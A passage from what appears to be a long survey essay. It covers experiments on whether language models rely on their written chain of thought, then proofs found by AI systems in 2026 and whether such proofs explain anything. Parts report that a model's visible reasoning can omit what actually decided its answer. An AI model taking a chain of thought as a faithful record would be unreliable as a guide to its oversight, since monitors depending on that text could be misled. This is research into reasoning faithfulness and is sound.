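| Insert activations at a random position | 11.3% |

By either method, the answer depended on most of the written steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps. Their own method may understate it, because they changed only one layer at a time and the layers below still held the original name. The true figure could lie between the two.

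The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less, and increasingly less as the questions got longer, from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six. The larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. Two small models from one family are too few to establish a trend with size, and both were prompted to write down every step.

### Correct answers from failed chains

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had a model solve word problems from GSM8K with a chain of thought and saved its activations. They then told it to answer the same problems without showing any steps, and inserted the saved activations from one token of the chain at a time. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain and 8.7% without one. For 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all those on which the chain had failed, at least one insertion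 led to the correct answer. The figure for Qwen 2.5 7B was 99.7%.

Much of this is because only at least one insertion had to succeed. The researchers tried every token of the chain at about half of the layers, so a chain of 150 tokens gave Llama about 2,400 chances. Random vectors of the same size produced the correct answer in 20.7% of the cases where an insertion had succeeded. The saved activations worked much more often than that, so they did contain something useful, but the result doesn't mean that the model knew the answer all along.

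Inserting activations from verbs worked in 42% of attempts with Llama, while inserting those from numbers used in a calculation worked in only 13%. Tokens from the first quarter of the chain did better than tokens from the last quarter, where a stored solution ought to be most complete. Successful insertions often made the model write out its reasoning despite the instruction not to, and early tokens helped most when it had room to do so. In many cases, then, the insertion may have prompted the model to work the problem out in text, which would make the written steps more important.

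*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features active in five models when they answered directly and when they answered after a chain of thought, and found considerable overlap. Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer, but the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of the drop. Some of the features that affected the answer represented ideas that never appeared in the chain's wording. The study covered only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the chain, so the model could reach these answers without the written steps.

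### Reasoning in the text or behind it

According to Wang, writing out steps might help because the hidden states carry the reasoning, because the text carries it, or because the model benefits from more computation in any form. If the text carries the reasoning, changing what a line means should change the answer, and the same number of unrelated tokens should not work as well. If the hidden states carry it, the answer should form there before it appears in the text, and altering those states should change the answer even when the text is incomplete or misleading.

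Several findings suggest that the hidden states, more than the written steps, produce the answer. Siddharth Boppana and colleagues reported in 2026 that they could often read a model's final answer from its activations before the chain mentioned it. The unmentioned hints and the long stretches of idle checking also show that a chain can be a poor record of what decided an answer. Wang would reconsider his preference for the hidden states if carefully matched experiments repeatedly showed that changing the text has more effect than changing the hidden states.

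The case that the text is part of the computation is strongest for tasks that require many steps, each dependent on the last, such as a long game with five cups. The experiment with invented names comes close to the test that Wang asks for. Editing one name barely changes the amount of computation, yet the answer usually changed to the one that the new name implied. The algebra results from 2023 also support this view, since the model relied most on its chain of thought where it did worst without one.

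The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A written step affects the answer by being turned back into activations, and the computation between one line and the next happens inside the network. Mosh Levy and colleagues call the tokens of a chain an "externalized computational state", much like the figures someone jots down during a long sum. The person may need those figures to get the result, even if nobody else can tell from them how one led to the next.

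How much of the reasoning passes through the written steps depends on both the problem and the model. Recent frontier models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning than earlier ones did. A larger model may not need the steps that a small model needs, even if both write exactly the same text.

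## Impossibility proofs found by AI, and whether they explain

Each line of a mathematical proof must follow from the lines before it, so readers can judge a proof without knowing what went on in the mind or network that wrote it. Some proofs also establish that something could not be the case, which is what the 2023 essay requires of an intelligent system. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems found several such proofs that mathematicians had wanted for decades.

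### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians estimate how many there are up to x with a function, the logarithmic integral. Up to one million there are 78,498 primes, and the estimate is about 78,628. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the size of such errors with the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

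Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4 and the other negative even numbers, called its trivial zeros. Riemann hypothesized that every other zero has a real part of 1/2, which would put them all on a single line.

The Riemann hypothesis rules out nontrivial zeros off the line with real part 1/2. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. At one million, the error cannot exceed about 550. Number theorists could also say that a zero with real part 0.6 would have repeatedly caused errors of roughly x^0.6 in the count up to x, however large x became.

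On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check step by step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of formal mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

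### VP ≠ VNP

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof about two formulas for a square table of numbers, or matrix. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) describes the formulas in plain words. Each way of picking one number from every row, without using any column twice, gives a product of the picked numbers. The permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same except that half of the products are subtracted. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

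With 20 rows, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products to add. For the determinant, a shortcut reduces the work to a few thousand steps. Nobody had found one for the permanent, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. The conjecture concerns circuits, which build a formula from additions and multiplications and may reuse intermediate results. VP contains the formulas that circuits of polynomial size can compute. VNP contains sums of such formulas over exponentially many cases. The permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, so VP and VNP differ if and only if no polynomial-size circuit computes it.

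Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for a matrix with n rows must have size at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)). This bound grows faster than any polynomial n^k, because n^k equals 2^(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n, however large k is. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the required size could be far above the new minimum. P versus NP remains open, and Lance Fortnow doubts that AI will settle it soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

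### A supposed impossibility that AI refuted

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Many theorists believed it, and a large body of work used it as a premise.

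In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that break this limit. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's bound grows like n × log log n / √(log n). Its ratio to n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. The gain is purely theoretical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the better of OpenAI's two versions tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

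The 3-SAT refutation is useful evidence about what a model takes from its training text, because the model reached a conclusion that most of the literature had assumed was false. The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP were both widely believed, so a model could have learned those conclusions, though not the proofs, by reading.

In one case, AI found both a faster way to multiply matrices and a limit on how fast it can be done. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In October an OpenAI model found a method that takes about n^2.25 steps, and in November OpenAI proved that no arithmetic circuit can improve on the exponent 2.25. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch had suspected 2.25 might be the limit, but he writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that a proof of this had never occurred to him.

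### How much people contributed

Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis for months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Faisal, in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the proof and wrote a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. People contributed least to the 3-SAT algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found its core on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens.

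Two days after the Riemann proof was released, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called it amazing but argued that current AI could not have done it alone (*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, 2026). That may well be true of this proof, but it isn't true of all hard mathematics, since AI had already found the 3-SAT algorithm unaided. Unaided success is still the exception. When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in October, Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that its model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received.

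Marcus also stressed that the proof relied on Lean and on Mathlib, whose two million lines people had built up over years. This matters when testing the critique of language models, because Claude had help from a library and a checker. Lean checks whether an argument works, but Alpöge and Claude still had to find one.

Marcus compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by brute force. If the comparison is right, AI may be able to prove that something is impossible without explaining why.

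### Two ways to prove that a board cannot be covered

A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares, but 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cannot cover it. A computer could prove this by trying every arrangement and finding that none works, but that would not give a reason why it is impossible.

Because of how the squares are coloured, 31 dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each.

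This argument also lets a reader answer the what-if questions that Woodward requires an explanation to address. If the missing corners had been at two ends of the same edge, they would have had different colours, the remaining squares would have included equal numbers of each colour, and the dominoes would in fact have fitted. It also covers every larger board with an even number of squares on each side, whereas the search would have to start again for each size.

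The philosopher Mark Steiner gave an account of this difference in *Mathematical Explanation* (1978). He held that an explanatory proof depends on a characterising property of something in the theorem. If one substitutes a different object and keeps the proof idea, the result should change in step. Take the proof that √2 is not a fraction:

1. Suppose that √2 = a/b for whole numbers a and b. Then a² = 2b².
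2. Split both sides into prime factors. Squaring doubles the number of 2s, so a² contains an even number of them.
3. For the same reason b² contains an even number of 2s, so 2b² contains an odd number.
4. No number has both an even and an odd number of 2s, so there is no such fraction.

The same idea works for √3 if one counts factors of 3. It fails for √4 because 4 adds two factors of 2 instead of one. It should fail there, since √4 = 2, which is rational.

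Marc Lange, in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), begins instead with what strikes people about a result. Writing the three digits in any row, column or diagonal of a calculator's keypad forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321 or 951159. All sixteen of these numbers are divisible by 37. Checking them one at a time establishes this but makes it look like a coincidence. A better proof uses the fact that the three digits always change in equal steps, so they are a, a + d and a + 2d. The number is then 1,221 × (91a + 10d), and 1,221 is 33 × 37. On Lange's account, this proof explains the result because it derives a striking feature that all the numbers share from another feature they share.

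Steiner and Lange would both prefer the proof that colours the squares to the search, but they disagree about how much explanation depends on the audience. Steiner thinks a proof's explanatory power comes from the property it uses. Lange thinks a proof can explain a result only if the result has a striking feature, so explanation depends partly on what people notice.

### Searches and arguments in the AI proofs

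One of OpenAI's October results closely resembles the chessboard puzzle. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four by finding a network of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured this way with four colours. OpenAI's model has now ruled out five.

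The model first proved that if any five-colouring exists, then so does a more regular kind, to which mathematicians can apply tools for measuring area. It then proved that no five-colouring of this kind exists. Mathematicians had studied regular colourings before, but had not used them to draw a conclusion about all colourings. Gasarch explains in Computational Complexity's *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026) that when he heard the news, he wrongly assumed that the model had searched for a larger network.

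"Brute force" is therefore a poor description of at least this proof. It is harder to judge whether the proof explains its result. By Steiner's standard, someone should be able to say where the argument breaks down with more colours. It must break down at seven colours, if not sooner, because seven are enough.

VP ≠ VNP allows a similar check. Aaronson points out that in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same operation, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Any correct proof that the permanent is hard must therefore fail in that arithmetic, and an explanatory one should show where. Within a day of the release, Aaronson could describe the proofs in outline. Both shorten or compress something and finish with diagonalisation, an old technique for building an object that differs from every item on a list. He had begun to understand the proofs,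 although he said he understood little of the details so far.

### Proofs that nobody can read

Alpöge released the Lean code for the Riemann proof without a paper, so the proof came with no outline of this kind. He first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called the figure a joke, and that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

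In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that such a result lacks what mathematicians value in a proof. For most of history, people could prove a new theorem only if they grasped the ideas that make it true. They could then share those ideas, and anyone else could in principle check the argument for themselves. A formal proof spells out every inference, so a machine can check it even if no one understands it. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that mathematicians may need a new ideal of proof, centred on intelligibility.

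Critics are right that a certificate of correctness gives no understanding. The Lean and Mathlib communities implied this when they said they looked forward to work that would help explain the proof's ideas. The critics' point about trust is weaker. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) estimates that reading the code would take more than 13 working years. But *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat that check, and people can read the checker's code. Mathematicians who use a theorem from another field often have less evidence that it is correct.

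Some of the disagreement is about the word "proof". Cutts recalls the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg saying a year earlier that he would not count a huge Lean file as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, cites David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Lean code is much closer to this than any journal article is, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to publish in Hilbert's format. A proof that satisfies Hilbert's definition may still explain nothing to its readers.

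Mathematicians were checking proofs without understanding why the results held long before AI. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student in 1985 he worked through a manuscript by Johan Håstad. He checked every step but had no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof. He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

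This process has been quicker with the AI proofs. By October 28, two days after OpenAI announced its 3-SAT algorithm, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that aimed for simplicity rather than the best bound. Fortnow advises readers to start with O'Donnell's. Within a month, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026). The Riemann proof has also become shorter. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports successful checks of a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the original and is more than 200 times shorter.

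These developments weaken Marcus's complaint that the Riemann proof had yielded no new techniques or general lessons, since he made it after only two days. They don't yet answer it, because a shorter file can still be unreadable. But there is reason to expect new ideas in the proof. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

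The simpler 3-SAT proofs show that people could find an explanation in what the models had produced, but because people wrote them, they are weaker evidence that a model can supply one. Fortnow offers more direct evidence. He asked Claude to rewrite one of the hard-to-read proofs in OpenAI's October release, and he thinks Claude writes up such results better than the model that found them. A stricter test would be to ask a model why its proof about the permanent does not also apply to the determinant, and have specialists mark the answer. A model that had only assembled valid steps might not be able to explain why.

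### Whether a proof checker supplies the missing criticism

According to Chomsky and his co-authors, people arrive at explanations by proposing and then criticising them, and machine learning has no counterpart to the criticism. The proof checker Lean supplies some of it. If the statements were correctly written in Lean and the checker had no bugs, it would reject all the supposed proofs of false statements that GPT-5 wrote in the *BrokenMath* tests. The model would then have to find its mistake or give up.

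Gasarch warns in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that Lean may verify a different theorem from the one people intended. Suppose someone asks for whole numbers with x³ + y³ = z³ and forgets to exclude zero. Lean would accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³, although the equation has no solution in positive whole numbers. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the formal statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

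Bugs in proof checkers were also a realistic worry. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the number of errors found in them in 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding them. Breitner responded by building a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability, and it was one of several that accepted the Riemann proof.

Even a perfect proof checker does only part of what a critic does. When it rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true. It also doesn't compare explanations. Lean would accept both the exhaustive search of the chessboard and the argument from colours, whereas critics in Popper's tradition would look for the account that rules out more. People still have to make that comparison, or models have to learn to make it.

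Some signs suggest that models can criticise without a checker. Anthropic reports that Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in an earlier attempt but found a related result about the zeta function. Claude first responded to this result with scepticism and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. This is a company's account of a single case. Models have also helped people criticise one another's work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

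### Sciences without a checker

In most of science, no program can certify an argument, but physics comes close when a problem has a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert up to a day. The model got 49 final answers right. Graders first marked several of these wrong, but the model turned out to have found errors in the human solutions.

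A system that only reproduced what experts write would be unlikely to correct them on unpublished problems. But these were well-defined calculations, which mostly test whether a model can work out the consequences of a theory, not whether it can propose one or recognise which result needs explaining.

Models do worse when they have to decide what matters. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

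The tasks come from a single organisation, and a model can fall short of a professional researcher's standard and still explain a great deal. But the faults are relevant to whether models can explain. On Lange's account, explanation depends on noticing which feature of a result calls for a reason, so a model that misses the key finding will often explain the wrong thing. A model that relies on its first attempt has failed to criticise its own work, and these tasks had no Lean check to reject a faulty attempt and prompt another.
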